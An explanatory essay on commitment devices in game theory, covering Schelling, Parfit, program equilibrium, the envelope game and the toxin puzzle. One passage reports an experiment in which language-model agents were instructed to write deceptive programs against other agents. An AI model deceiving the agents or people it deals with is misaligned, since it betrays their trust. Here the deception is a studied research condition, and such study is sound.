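Seeing a lock may not be enough to make her swerve if she suspects it is fake. Suppose she assigns probability b to the lock being real and expects a driver with a fake lock to swerve. Swerving is then worth 3 − 2b to her and driving on is worth 5 − 5b, so she will swerve only if b is above 2/3.

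Schelling's advice to someone who wants others to believe a claim is to make it true. His example is a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay $16,000. The seller will not believe that $16,000 is his limit, so the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will pay no more than that, forfeiting $5,000 if he pays more. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 including the forfeit, so he really would walk away, and he only needs to show the seller the bet. A forfeit of less than $4,000 would not be enough, because he would still gain by paying slightly more than $16,000.

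Finally, the commitment has to be hard to undo. If the driver has the key to the lock in his pocket and the other driver knows it, she can drive on and rely on him to use it. The buyer's bet has a similar weakness. The third party collects only if the price goes above $16,000. If the seller threatens to sell at $16,000 unless the third party cancels the bet, the third party gains nothing by refusing, so he may cancel it for a small fee. Schelling suggests that the buyer could bet with many people, so that it would cost too much to bring them all into the negotiation.

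### Threats, and a kidnapper who wants to let his victim go

A threat is a commitment to do something harmful if the other person does not comply. Ellsberg's *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), first given as a lecture in 1959, models it as a game in which the victim resists or complies, and the threatener then accepts the result or punishes them. Threats tend to be implausible because punishing the victim would also hurt the threatener. Schelling applies this point to countries in *The Art of Commitment*. Others take it for granted that a country will defend its own territory, but it has to work to convince them that it will defend other places.

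People can protect themselves from threats by making themselves unable to comply, or unable to prove that they have complied. Schelling's examples include an old English law that made paying off coastal pirates a grave offence, and the secret ballot. A voter who cannot prove how he voted is a poor target for intimidation, since any punishment would be unrelated to his vote. Secrecy has to be compulsory, because if voters could choose to reveal their votes, a bully could demand that they do so.

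A commitment can also help both sides. Schelling describes a kidnapper who would like to release his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will inform on him. The prisoner would gladly promise to stay silent, but neither can find a way to make the promise binding.

Suppose the kidnapper values releasing the prisoner at 5 if the prisoner stays silent and at 0 if he informs the police, and values killing him at 2. The prisoner values going free and informing at 10, going free and staying silent at 9, and dying at 0. Once free, he would gain 1 by informing. The kidnapper foresees this and kills him, so they get 2 and 0 respectively, when they could have had 5 and 9.

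Schelling's solution is for the prisoner to give the kidnapper something he could use for blackmail. If the prisoner has done something shameful, he can confess it, and if he hasn't, he can do it now, in front of the kidnapper. He will then stay silent as long as exposure would reduce his payoff by more than the 1 he would gain by informing. The drawback is that the kidnapper can go on blackmailing him for other things. Schelling compares this to a corporation's legal right to be sued, which nobody enjoys using, but nobody would lend the corporation money if it lacked that right.

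### The drug in Parfit's armed robbery

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit used Schelling's ideas to argue that it can be rational to make oneself irrational. His example is a man who drugs himself during a robbery. The man has called the police, but they will take at least fifteen minutes to arrive, and the robber will start shooting the man's children in five unless he gets the gold from the safe. If the man opens the safe, the robber may kill the whole family to stop them describing his car. If he refuses, the robber may kill a child to show that he is serious.

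Once the man has taken the drug, he tells the robber that he loves his children and so would like them killed. When the robber tortures him, he says it is agony and asks for more. The robber can only flee, and he has less reason to kill a witness who is in no state to write down his number plate.

After taking the drug, the man can still hear the threats, feel pain and move the hand that would open the safe. He even says that he loves his children. But the drug has broken the connection between caring about something and acting to protect it. A threat works only through that connection, so the robber has nothing to gain by carrying the threat out.

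The same connection normally keeps the man from hurting his family, so the drug is dangerous. Parfit says the danger is small because the man has no gun. Suppose the family has a 50 per cent chance of dying if he stays sane, whether or not he opens the safe. If the drug lowers the risk from the robber to 10 per cent, taking it is rational as long as it adds less than 40 percentage points of risk from the man himself.

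The robber made his threat before the man took the drug, but the drug could still work because the robber was free to change his mind. If he had instead set a bomb to explode unless someone opened the safe, taking the drug would have got the children killed. Schelling's general point is that an agent who wants to become obstinate or unreachable should do so before the other side has committed itself.

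The drug also helps only if the robber notices the change and believes it. A robber who suspected the victim was pretending might shoot a child as a test. The drug would not stop a robber who killed for pleasure, since his threats never depended on getting the gold.

Schelling lists other defences against extortion, including having one's assets legally impounded and breaking the hand one signs cheques with. He also mentions the time locks on bank vaults. If the man's safe had a time lock, with a notice on the front, the robber would have had no reason to threaten him, and the man would have stayed sane. Impairing oneself makes sense mainly when there is no time to arrange a better defence.

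Parfit calls this case "rational irrationality" because it is rational for the man to take the drug but irrational for him to do what he does under its influence. Parfit (2001) defends this distinction against the philosopher David Gauthier, who holds that it can be rational to act on a disposition that is beneficial to have.

### Retaliation with nobody left to decide

The man on the drug recovers and Odysseus's crew untie him, but a commitment can also outlast the agent that made it. Suppose a government threatens to destroy any country that attacks it with nuclear weapons. After a devastating attack, retaliation would save nobody, and the leaders who made the threat might be dead. An enemy who expects the survivors to see no point in retaliating may decide to attack. An enemy who knows that a machine will retaliate automatically can't count on the survivors holding back.

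Schelling held that a threat is most credible when carrying it out leaves as little room as possible for judgement. He gave the example of a person who visibly carries explosives that any assault would set off. This person deters attackers better than if he kept control of the explosives, because people are less likely to trigger a response the more certain it is.

The only benefit of such a machine is that it deters attacks. If an attack happens anyway, the machine does great harm for no purpose. Schelling points out that when a threat has failed to deter, both sides would normally like to find a way out before the threatener acts on it. An automatic response gives them no chance to do so.

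The machine may also go off by mistake. Suppose the government thinks the machine would lower the chance of an attack from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, and that a mistaken launch would do as much harm as an attack. Leaving aside the harm done by retaliating after a real attack, the machine is worth having only if the chance of a mistaken launch is below 4 per cent. If the government keeps the machine secret, it runs the risk of a mistaken launch without deterring anyone.

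The precise trigger for a threat has to be something visible, so mistakes are hard to rule out. Schelling notes that a threat may need to penalise carrying weapons instead of using them, or being near a crime instead of committing it. A mechanical response will therefore sometimes punish people who meant no harm. Where the forbidden act comes in steps, he recommends a series of small punishments, such as a modest penalty for each step a man takes towards a dog he means to kick. The threatener can then show that he is serious without doing much damage, and a mistake does less harm.

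### A program that cooperates with its own copy

A computer program also acts without consulting its author, and other programs can read it before it acts. Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, uses this to get cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. Whatever the other does, each player does better by defecting, so both defect and get 1.

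Now suppose each player submits a program that will choose for them after reading the other player's program. Tennenholtz's program cooperates if the two programs' texts are identical and defects otherwise. If both players submit it, both cooperate and get 3. If one player submits anything else, his opponent's program defects, so he gets at most 1. Neither player can gain by switching to another program, and Tennenholtz calls this a program equilibrium.

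*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) explains that the program does not need a special link to its own text, because a programmer can write code that reproduces itself. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the same program to work by McAfee in 1984, Howard in 1988 and Rubinstein in 1998, all before Tennenholtz's paper.

The method assumes that players cannot change their programs after submitting them and that the computer runs the same text it shows the other player. Otherwise, a player could display the cooperative program and run one that defects.

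Both drivers could do well in Chicken with a similar program, one that swerves against a copy of itself and drives on against any other program. Two copies get 3 each, and any other program gets at most 1 against it. But if the other program always drives on, both cars crash, which is worse for the punisher than swerving. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the punishment is to defect, which is the player's best choice against a defector anyway.

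Tennenholtz proves a general result of this kind. A player's threat point is the most the player can secure when all the others try to hold that player's payoff down. In Chicken it is 1. Any outcome the players could reach by choosing their actions independently, and that gives each of them at least their threat point, is the result of some program equilibrium. Economists had already proved similar results, known as folk theorems, for games that the same players repeat many times, but Tennenholtz's result applies to games played only once.

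### Conditional commitments without circles

Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, in *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency*, extend the idea from programs to commitment devices in general, such as agents, contracts and advertisements. Conditional commitments can easily become circular. If two shops each advertise that they will sell a television for $50 less than any competitor, no pair of prices can satisfy both advertisements. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by letting each device respond to the other player's *device* rather than to the other player's final action. An advertisement would have to specify a price for every advertisement the competitor might run.

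They illustrate this with a divorce in which each spouse can cooperate or be aggressive, with payoffs like those of the Prisoner's Dilemma. Flexible lawyers cooperate with each other and are aggressive towards everyone else. Tough lawyers are always aggressive. Suppose the wife has hired a flexible lawyer. With the earlier payoffs, the husband gets 3 if he also hires a flexible one and 1 if he hires a tough one. If he represents himself, he gets 1 by being aggressive and 0 by cooperating. So both spouses hire flexible lawyers, who cooperate.

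The scheme is voluntary, since each player can decline to commit and play the original game. If one player declines, the other's device can respond to the lack of a commitment, but not to the action the uncommitted player chooses.

Kalai and colleagues prove that in any two-player game where both sides know all the payoffs, devices of this kind can produce every possible pair of average payoffs that gives each player at least their threat point. Their theorem goes further than Tennenholtz's because it covers outcomes that require the players to coordinate. Suppose two firms can each enter a market. A firm that enters alone gets 10, two that enter together get 1 each, and a firm that stays out gets 0. If the firms randomise independently, the most they can both expect is about 2.8, when each enters with probability 5/9. They would average 5 each if they could take turns entering alone, but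 they play only once.

The firms can instead use their devices to run a lottery. Each firm's device includes a number between 0 and 1. One way to combine the numbers is to add them and keep only the fractional part. The result is random as long as either firm chose its number at random, so neither can rig the draw alone. The winner enters and the loser stays out, so each firm's expected payoff is 5. If a firm refuses to take part, its competitor enters anyway, and the firm that refused can get at most 1.

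### Cooperating with programs that are not copies

Tennenholtz's program is fragile. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) notes that the program will defect against a version of itself that differs only in a comment, which has no effect on what the program does. Two players who had the same intention but wrote their code separately would almost certainly defect.

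An alternative, described in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026), is a program that cooperates only if it can prove, within a fixed length, that the other program will cooperate with it. Two such programs cooperate with each other if the length limit is high enough, even though each seems to be waiting for the other. This follows from a theorem by the logician Martin Löb, which holds that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true", it can also prove the statement. Take the statement that both programs cooperate. If it had a proof, both programs would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. By Löb's theorem, the statement therefore has a proof, and both programs cooperate when they find it.

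Such programs do not need matching code to cooperate. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) shows that they can also be unexploitable, meaning they never cooperate with a program that defects against them.

Another approach is to simulate the other program. Two programs that each simulated the other in full would never finish, so *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld 2019) proposes a program that cooperates with a small probability ε and otherwise simulates how the other program would play against it and copies that move. At ε = 0.05, a chain of simulations between two such programs lasts about 20 steps on average and always ends in cooperation. A program that always defects gets an average of 1.2 against this program, far less than the 3 it would get by cooperating. Unlike the proof-based program, this one can lose a little to a defector, because it sometimes cooperates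 when the other defects.

Programs may also have only partial information about each other. Duclaux and colleagues model this by giving each program a set of probabilities for what the other might be, instead of the other program's code. With no information, the game is the ordinary one. In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, more transparency increased both the cooperation that an equilibrium could sustain and the cooperation that emerged when more successful programs spread through a population.

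### Language models that read one another's code

Conditional cooperation can do better than defection even when players sometimes misjudge each other. Suppose each player cooperates only if it judges the other to be a conditional cooperator, and each judgement is independently right with probability r. With the payoffs above, two conditional cooperators each expect 1 + 3r − r², while a player who always defects expects 5 − 4r against one of them. Conditional cooperation does better when r is above about 0.63.

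Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested how well language models can read strategic code. They gave models 239 programs for playing a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten consecutive rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, judged 88 per cent of the programs correctly when the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84 per cent when they scrambled every name. Models did worse on programs that made random choices. Newer models would probably score higher. But these programs were not written to deceive, and a conditional cooperator mostly needs to catch programs that are.

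Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had agents based on Kimi K2 write programs that played against each other. They told some agents to maximise their own payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. The deceptive agents did not do much better than their opponents, even though they wrote programs designed to mislead. In a simulation where more successful types spread, either the cooperative or the deceptive type could take over a population playing the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid, agents that simply maximised their payoff drove out both other types.

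These agents could rewrite their programs after every ten moves, so each program bound its author only briefly. The programs used the opponent's code most at the start, but soon relied mainly on the opponent's past moves. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, many agents settled on versions of tit for tat, which copies the other player's last move and doesn't need to read any code. The experiment is therefore only a weak test of Tennenholtz's idea, which matters most when the players meet once and have no history.

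## Why might others trust an agent more for not weighing the costs?

The driver who locks his steering wheel benefits by giving up an option. An agent can sometimes get a similar benefit while keeping all its options, if others can see that it has not checked what they are worth. *Cooperate without looking* (Hoffman, Yoeli and Nowak, 2015) gives the example of asking colleagues to proofread a paper. One agrees at once, while another first asks how long it is. Both may do the work, but people tend to trust the first more, because the second might refuse a long one.

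Good's theorem doesn't apply to the first colleague, even though the number of pages is free and relevant information. The theorem assumes that nobody reacts to what the agent learns, and here somebody does.

### The envelope game

Hoffman and colleagues model this as a game that two players, here a woman and a man, may repeat for many rounds. Each round has four steps:

1. Chance sets how tempting it is for her to defect, and an envelope holds the answer.
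2. She opens the envelope or leaves it closed.
3. She cooperates or defects.
4. He has seen both of her choices, and he either ends the relationship or continues it.

The last column gives figures for a worked example.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Probability that the temptation is low | 0.8 |
| w | Probability of another round if he continues | 0.8 |
| a | Her payoff in a round when she cooperates | 1 |
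| c_l | Her payoff when she defects and the temptation is low | 2 |
| c_h | Her payoff when she defects and the temptation is high | 12 |
| b | His payoff when she cooperates | 1 |
| d | His payoff when she defects | −6 |

The model assumes that c_h > c_l > a > 0, so within a single round she always gains by defecting. It also assumes that b > 0 > d, that p is above a half, and that

pb + (1 − p)d < 0

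This last condition means he would rather have no relationship than one with an opportunist, someone who cooperates only when the temptation is low. In the example, an opportunist gives him an average of 0.8 − 1.2, or −0.4, in the first round.

If she always cooperates and he always continues, they can expect 1/(1 − w) rounds, which is 5 here. The next table gives her total expected payoff first and his second.

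| What she does | He leaves if she looks or defects | He leaves only if she defects | He always leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates without looking | 5, 5 | 5, 5 | 1, 1 |
| Looks and cooperates anyway | 1, 1 | 5, 5 | 1, 1 |
| Looks and cooperates only if the temptation is low | 3.2, −0.4 | 8.9, −1.1 | 3.2, −0.4 |
| Always defects | 4, −6 | 4, −6 | 4, −6 |

If he leaves whenever she looks or defects, she does best to cooperate without looking. This is an equilibrium when

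a/(1 − w) ≥ p·c_l + (1 − p)·c_h

In the example, the relationship is worth 5 to her, and a single defection without looking is worth an average of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 12, or 4. If he left only when she defected, she would look, and she would defect when the temptation was 12. Cooperating after looking is an equilibrium only when the relationship is worth at least as much as the highest temptation, or a/(1 − w) ≥ c_h, whereas cooperating without looking only requires it to be worth at least as much as the average temptation.

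The closed envelope therefore matters most when the relationship is of middling value, which with these payoffs means an expected length of between 4 and 12 rounds. In a shorter relationship, she would defect even without looking. In a longer one, no temptation would be worth losing him for, so he would have no reason to care whether she looked. Hoffman and colleagues give the example of a business partner whose calculations you need not mind, because cutting you out of a deal would lose him a valuable long-term partnership.

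### Why cooperating afterwards does not help

Suppose she opens the envelope, finds a temptation of 2 and cooperates. He has lost nothing, but he still has reason to leave, because an opportunist would have done the same. In four rounds out of five, an opportunist acts just like a loyal partner. She also can't reassure him by promising to cooperate whatever the envelope holds, since he knows that a temptation of 12 is worth more to her than the relationship.

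It is less obvious why he should pay attention to whether she looks if she never does, since he gets 5 either way, as the top row of the table shows. Hoffman and colleagues answer that he does better by paying attention if there is even a small chance that she will look. They show that the equilibrium can also meet a stricter condition, that he would want to carry out his threat to leave.

Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak (2015), in *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game*, point out a weakness in this answer. In the original model, his threat makes sense because a player who has looked once will defect in every later round, however small the temptation. Real people who look would probably keep cooperating when the temptation was small.

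The partner wants the agent to ignore only the cost to itself. Hoffman and colleagues note that voters want a politician to think carefully about how many people an invasion would kill, but not about how it would affect the next election. The model does not support thoughtlessness in general, because an agent that ignored the costs to its partner would be a worse partner.

### How the habit could spread

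Few people who feel it is wrong to count favours between friends have worked out an equilibrium, so Hoffman and colleagues simulated two populations in which strategies spread in proportion to their payoffs, as they might through learning, imitation or evolution. For each of 50 values of a, they ran 10,000 simulations of 1,000 generations, each starting from a random mixture of strategies.

The populations settled into patterns that matched the equilibria. In one, the first players cooperated without looking, and enough of their partners left players who looked to make looking unprofitable. With the payoffs above, about 68 per cent of partners would have to leave when the first player looked. The rest could ignore looking and leave only when the first player defected.

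The simulations show that players could acquire an aversion to looking without understanding what it is for. But some simulated populations ended up in mutual distrust instead, in which she always defects and he always leaves. Mutual distrust is an equilibrium for every set of payoffs the model allows, so players need not acquire the aversion.

### A version played once

Hilbe and colleagues remove the need for a long relationship by changing the order of moves. She looks or does not look, and he then decides whether to exit, which gives both players 0. If he stays, she cooperates or defects and the game ends. They also change the payoffs so that c_h > a > c_l, which means that when the temptation is low, cooperating is in her own interest. His loss from a defection can now depend on the temptation, and d_h is his payoff if she defects when it is high. She cooperates without looking, and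 he stays, when

(c_h − a)/(c_h − c_l) ≤ p < −d_h/(b − d_h)

In the simulations, cooperation is worth 4 to each player. If she defects, she gets 1 and he gets −2 when her temptation is low, and she gets 5 and he gets −10 when it is high. The limits on p are then 0.25 and about 0.71.

At p = 0.4, he would expect 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 10, or −4.4, if she looked, so he would exit. If she does not look, she expects 3.4 from defecting and 4 from cooperating, so she cooperates and he can safely stay. At p = 0.1, she would defect even without looking, so he exits. At p = 0.8, he expects 1.2 even if she looks and defects whenever the temptation is high. He therefore lets her look, and she defects one time in five. Making high temptations rarer can thus reduce cooperation, because he no longer needs to insist that she keep the envelope closed.

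Not looking is most useful when her defection would hurt him most at the times she is most tempted. If his losses were reversed, with −10 when the temptation is low and −2 when it is high, the upper limit on p would fall from 0.71 to 0.33.

This version has only one equilibrium for any set of payoffs, and it does not need the odd assumption that a player who looks will always defect. But her only chance to open the envelope comes before he decides whether to stay. If she could open it after he had agreed to stay, she would, and he would foresee this and exit.

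### Saving effort or earning trust

People might also cooperate without calculating just to save effort. That reason applies whenever thinking takes more effort than it is likely to be worth, even for an agent on its own. In the envelope game, however, looking takes no effort and the information is valuable. If she could look without his knowledge and he left only after a defection, her expected payoff would rise from 5 to 8.9.

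An agent might avoid calculating the costs to save effort or to earn trust, and these two explanations lead to different predictions. If the costs became quicker to work out, an agent trying to save effort would have less reason to avoid calculating them, but an agent trying to earn trust would not. An agent that only wants to save effort also should not calculate less when somebody is watching.

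Jordan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*, ran two experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Participants played economic games in which cooperating had a cost. In the first experiment, they could reveal the exact cost before deciding, and those who left it hidden counted as not calculating. The second measured how long participants spent considering the costs. In both, participants were more likely to cooperate without calculating when others could observe how they made the decision.

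In the experiments, people judged uncalculating cooperators more trustworthy than calculating ones, and they were right. Not calculating therefore seems to have been evidence of what a person was like, whereas in the envelope game one player trusts the other because she lacks the information she would need to exploit him.

However, a later attempt to replicate the study failed. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, repeated 26 online experiments from the same journal, with samples averaging 3.5 times the size of the originals. Each replication had a 90 per cent chance of detecting an effect two thirds as large as the one first reported. Fourteen of the 26 succeeded. FORRT's online atlas of replications, in its entry for Jordan and colleagues' *Uncalculating cooperation is used to signal trustworthiness*,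 lists that study's replication among the failures. Across the failed replications, the average effect was at most about 5 per cent of its original size.

Holzmeister and colleagues retested only one result from each paper, so their failure to replicate it does not refute everything Jordan and colleagues found. But it makes Jordan and colleagues' experiments weak evidence that people avoid weighing the costs in order to win trust.

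Some related evidence has also weakened. Hoffman and colleagues cited findings that people cooperate more when they decide quickly. *Registered Replication Report* (Bouwmeester, Verkoeijen and colleagues, 2017) combined 21 replications of one such experiment, and the results were consistent with time pressure having no causal effect on cooperation. The envelope game doesn't depend on that effect, because it requires only that partners notice calculation and object to it. Hoffman and colleagues cite more direct support from a study in which people thought better of a fictional character who returned a lost wallet without hesitating than of one who hesitated. But readers risk nothing when they judge a character in a story, and their judgement may not predict whom they would trust with money.

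*Outcomes and expectations in dilemmas of trust* (Evans and Krueger, 2014) gives a reason to doubt that an agent earns more trust by not weighing the costs. In two experiments, people deciding whether to trust someone focused on what they themselves might gain or lose and gave too little weight to how tempted the other person would be. Such people might never ask whether the agent had weighed the costs.

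### Secret looks and false alarms

The partner must be able to tell whether the agent has weighed the costs. Hoffman and colleagues think partners often can, because deliberation slows people down, widens their pupils and prompts them to ask questions. They contrast their view with the economist Robert Frank's argument that people in love visibly commit themselves to staying. Critics replied to Frank that evolution could produce people who are in love today and leave tomorrow. Hoffman and colleagues need only the weaker assumption that nobody can weigh the costs while appearing not to. That assumption fails for an agent that can calculate quickly and silently.

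He does not have to notice every look to deter her from looking. Suppose that in the repeated game he detects each look with probability s and never makes a false accusation. Looking once, and defecting only if the temptation is high, is then worth 3.2 + 3.2(1 − s) to her, while not looking is worth 5, so she will keep the envelope closed if s is at least 0.44. False accusations do more damage than missed looks. Even if he detected every look, she would do better to defect at once if he wrongly accused her in more than about 6 per cent of rounds, because the relationship would be too likely to end anyway.

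She must also be able to avoid the information. A rival employer may tell her his salary offer, and once she knows that the temptation is 12, her earlier refusal to look gives her no reason to turn it down. So not looking is a weaker commitment than a locked steering wheel, and it protects the person who trusts her only against temptations she would have had to seek out.

### When the rare cost is very large

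When she cooperates without looking and the temptation happens to be high, she gives up 12 and keeps a relationship worth 5. She accepts this because she gains 3 by cooperating in each of the other cases, which are four times as common. She could still cooperate without looking if the high temptation were as much as 17. Above that, the average temptation would be worth more than the relationship, and she would defect without looking.

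Hoffman and colleagues suggest that the model can explain even people who risk dying for others, since the trust they earn may outweigh the risk. This stretches the model, which assumes that a player receives the payoff *a* whenever she cooperates and can always go on to the next round. A very large sacrifice may end the relationship, and with it the future benefits that were supposed to justify the sacrifice. If cooperating under a high temptation ruined the player and ended the relationship, cooperating without looking would be worth only about 2.8 to her, less than the 4 she could get by defecting at once.

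Society can lose as well. Hoffman and colleagues apply their model to taboos, such as the one against considering euthanasia, where people distrust anyone who even discusses the trade-off. They argue that laws based on such taboos are worse for society than they could be, because the people who advocate them gain trust while the harm falls on everyone.

### When nobody can see the reasons

If others cannot observe how an agent decides, they can still judge it strictly by what it does. *Why human societies adopt rigid moral rules* (Lie-Panis, Fitouchi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Alice, who has not cleaned the kitchen and tells her flatmate Bob that she is overwhelmed with work. Bob cannot tell whether this is true. Under a flexible norm he accepts plausible excuses, and under a rigid one he trusts her only if she cleans when it is her turn.

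In the model, people differ in δ, the weight they give to the next round relative to the present one. Suppose that contributing normally lowers a person's payoff by 0.5, being trusted in the next round raises it by 2, and a false excuse works 40 per cent of the time. Someone who faces no hardship then contributes under the flexible norm only if δ is at least 0.42, whereas 0.25 is enough under the rigid norm. People with a δ between these figures therefore contribute under the rigid norm when they would otherwise have made excuses.

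A rigid rule also makes some people contribute when the cost to them exceeds the benefit to others. If real hardship raises the cost to 2 and the contribution is worth 0.75 to others, each contribution is a net loss of 1.25. Anyone with a δ of at least two thirds will make it anyway, to avoid losing trust. Lie-Panis and colleagues therefore expect flexible norms among family and friends, and wherever hardship is easy to verify, but rigid rules among strangers and in large groups.

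## If binding oneself to an act is rational, is the act rational without the binding?

A driver who locks his steering wheel in a game of Chicken commits himself to driving straight on, which he would have reason not to do if he could still choose. Suppose the lock is broken, so he can still swerve. Philosophers who agree about when to bind oneself disagree about whether his reason to commit himself to driving on also gives him reason to drive on without the lock. They often discuss this question through a puzzle in which the agent has no commitment device.

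### The toxin puzzle

In *The Toxin Puzzle*, Kavka (1983) imagines a billionaire who offers someone a vial of toxin that would make them painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay them a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, they intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A reliable brain scanner will detect whether they have the intention. If they do, the money will be in their account by ten in the morning, hours before they would drink the toxin, and they can keep the money even if they then change their mind.

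Let the million be worth 100 to her, and let the illness cost her 10.

| | She drinks | She does not drink |
|---|---|---|
| She intends to drink at midnight | 90 | 100 |
| She does not intend to drink at midnight | −10 | 0 |

She can't get the 100 by planning to form the intention and then drop it after midnight. Someone who plans to change her mind does not intend to drink, and Kavka remarks that at most she intends to intend to drink.

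She would settle for 90, and a commitment device would get it for her. She could arrange for a hitman to kill her if she doesn't drink, or for everything she owns to go to her least favourite political party. Drinking would then be her best option tomorrow, so she could easily intend it tonight. She should pay up to 90 for such a device. But the billionaire's contract forbids outside incentives, hypnosis and arranging to forget the relevant facts. As midnight approaches, she can only tell herself that she will drink.

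The argument that this won't work has three steps:

1. She can intend to drink only if she expects to have a good enough reason to drink when the time comes.
2. Tomorrow afternoon she will deliberate again, and by then nothing she does can affect whether she has the money.
3. So she will have no reason to drink and a strong reason not to. She knows this tonight, and therefore cannot intend to drink.

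Kavka concludes that intentions are only partly under our control, because they depend on our reasons for acting, much as beliefs depend on evidence. Offering someone a million dollars to believe that it is raining gives her a reason to want the belief, but doesn't help her form it on a cloudless day.

The second step matters because an agent that never reopened its decisions would have no difficulty. Kavka allows that the agent might benefit from a promise to herself if she were one of those "strange people" who take pride in never releasing themselves from such promises, but he assumes that she isn't.

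The first step is more controversial. *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* argues that the obstacle is her belief that tomorrow she will have no motivating reason, meaning nothing that could explain her drinking the toxin intentionally. Such a reason could move her to drink without justifying it. *Rational Intentions and the Toxin Puzzle* (Mele 1996) questions both lessons Kavka draws, one about the nature of intention and the other about what follows when reasons to intend differ from reasons to act. In *Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs*, Mele asks whether a reason to intend could produce an intention, and then an act, when the agent has no reason for the act itself. If it could, we could no longer define an intentional act as one done for a reason.

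### Paradoxes of deterrence

Kavka had already met the same problem in nuclear strategy. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (1978), he considers a defender who can prevent an extremely harmful attack only by intending to retaliate against innocent people if it happens. He calls this a Special Deterrent Situation. When he describes a country in this position more fully, he grants that retaliating would punish the enemy's leaders and stop them from dominating the postwar world. But it would also kill many millions of civilians, set back the world's recovery, and perhaps put enough fallout and ash into the atmosphere to wipe out humanity.

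Suppose an attack would do 100 units of harm and retaliation would do another 100. Forming the intention to retaliate lowers the chance of an attack from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, which reduces the expected harm from 10 units to 0.01 × 200, or 2. Once an attack has happened, though, retaliating would only add another 100 units of harm.

So it seems right to form an intention that it would be wrong to carry out. But Kavka argues that a rational and morally good agent cannot have this intention. To prevent the attack, such an agent would have to deliberately corrupt itself, becoming willing to kill the innocent. Traditional morality condemns that too, since it holds that one should not intend what it would be wrong to do, or destroy one's own virtue. Kavka thinks these principles conflict with a plausible utilitarian judgement about such cases.

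Corruption may also have side effects, as Parfit's drug does. With the figures above, the defender gains 8 by forming the intention, so corrupting itself is worthwhile only if its new character is likely to do less than 8 units of harm in other ways.

David Lewis agrees with Kavka that it can be right to form an intention that it would be wrong to fulfil. But he points out in *Devil's Bargains* that not every case of deterrence is paradoxical, because forming the intention might be too risky or unlikely to succeed. If it reduced the chance of an attack only to 6 per cent, for example, the expected harm would still rise from 10 to 12, so forming the intention would be wrong too.

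### Gauthier's test for plans

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, thinks the woman should drink the toxin. He starts with a story adapted from David Hume. A farmer's crops will be ready next week and her neighbour's a week later. She would like his help, and he will help if he expects her to return the favour. But she is about to sell her farm and retire to Florida, she doesn't care about him, and he can tell whether she is sincere.

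Gauthier gives payoffs for a variant of this story that also fit the simple version. She gets 5 by harvesting alone, 8 if they help each other, and 10 if he helps her and she doesn't help him. His payoffs in the same three cases are 9, 10 and 0. If at each point she does what is best from then on, she will not return his help. She knows this, so she can't sincerely assure him that she will, and she harvests alone and gets 5.

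Gauthier denies that 5 is the best a rational person can do in her position. He argues that being rational does not limit what someone can do in the way that a lack of strength or talent does, and she is able to help the other farmer when his crops are ready. If reasoning correctly about her own good makes her poorer, Gauthier thinks we should question the account of correct reasoning.

His argument runs as follows:

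1. A way of deliberating is rational if using it serves the agent's aim better than any other way would.
2. Its effects include the acts it makes possible, such as giving a sincere assurance, as well as the acts it selects.
3. An agent that always asks what would be best from now on cannot give some very useful assurances.
4. So a rational agent will sometimes let an earlier commitment restrict its later choices, and an act is rational if this way of deliberating selects it.

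The restriction cannot be absolute. Gauthier gives the example of someone who promises to meet a friend "come what may", having forgotten that he needs the time to prepare for an important interview. To decide whether to keep a commitment, the agent compares how well its life will go if it does with how well it would have gone had it never made the commitment. If keeping it is at least as good, the agent chooses only among acts that fit the commitment. Otherwise, it does whatever is now best.

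The farmer should therefore return her neighbour's help, because she gets 8 by doing so and would have got 5 without the assurance. A buyer who offers $100 for something worth that much to him should pay even if he later realises that the seller would have accepted $50. The offer left him no worse off than making none, although he could have made a better one. If buyers reneged whenever they could have offered less, nobody would rely on their offers.

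By the same test, the woman should drink the toxin, since she gets 90 if she intends to drink and then does, and 0 if she never forms the intention. She can see tonight that drinking will be rational tomorrow, so she can intend to drink.

Gauthier also argues directly from the value of binding. Suppose the billionaire would accept an arrangement in which the agent spends the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in her mouth and a time lock that releases the toxin at eight. The prize would clearly be worth the uncomfortable night. He argues that it must then also be rational for her to make up her mind to drink and avoid the discomfort.

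This last argument shows that making up her mind would be the better means if she could do it, but not that drinking is rational once the money has arrived. A critic can agree that she should get herself to intend to drink, by any method that works, and still think she should pour the toxin away in the morning.

### Failed threats and bad luck

Gauthier's test gives a different result for threats. Two farmers share a lane, and one plans to stop helping to maintain it. The other threatens to stop too, which would be bad for both. If the first farmer ignores the threat, the second does worse by carrying it out than if she had never made it. So she should not carry it out, and because she knows this in advance, she can't sincerely make it. Gauthier had defended the rationality of nuclear deterrence in earlier papers, and he accepts that this reasoning undermines his defence.

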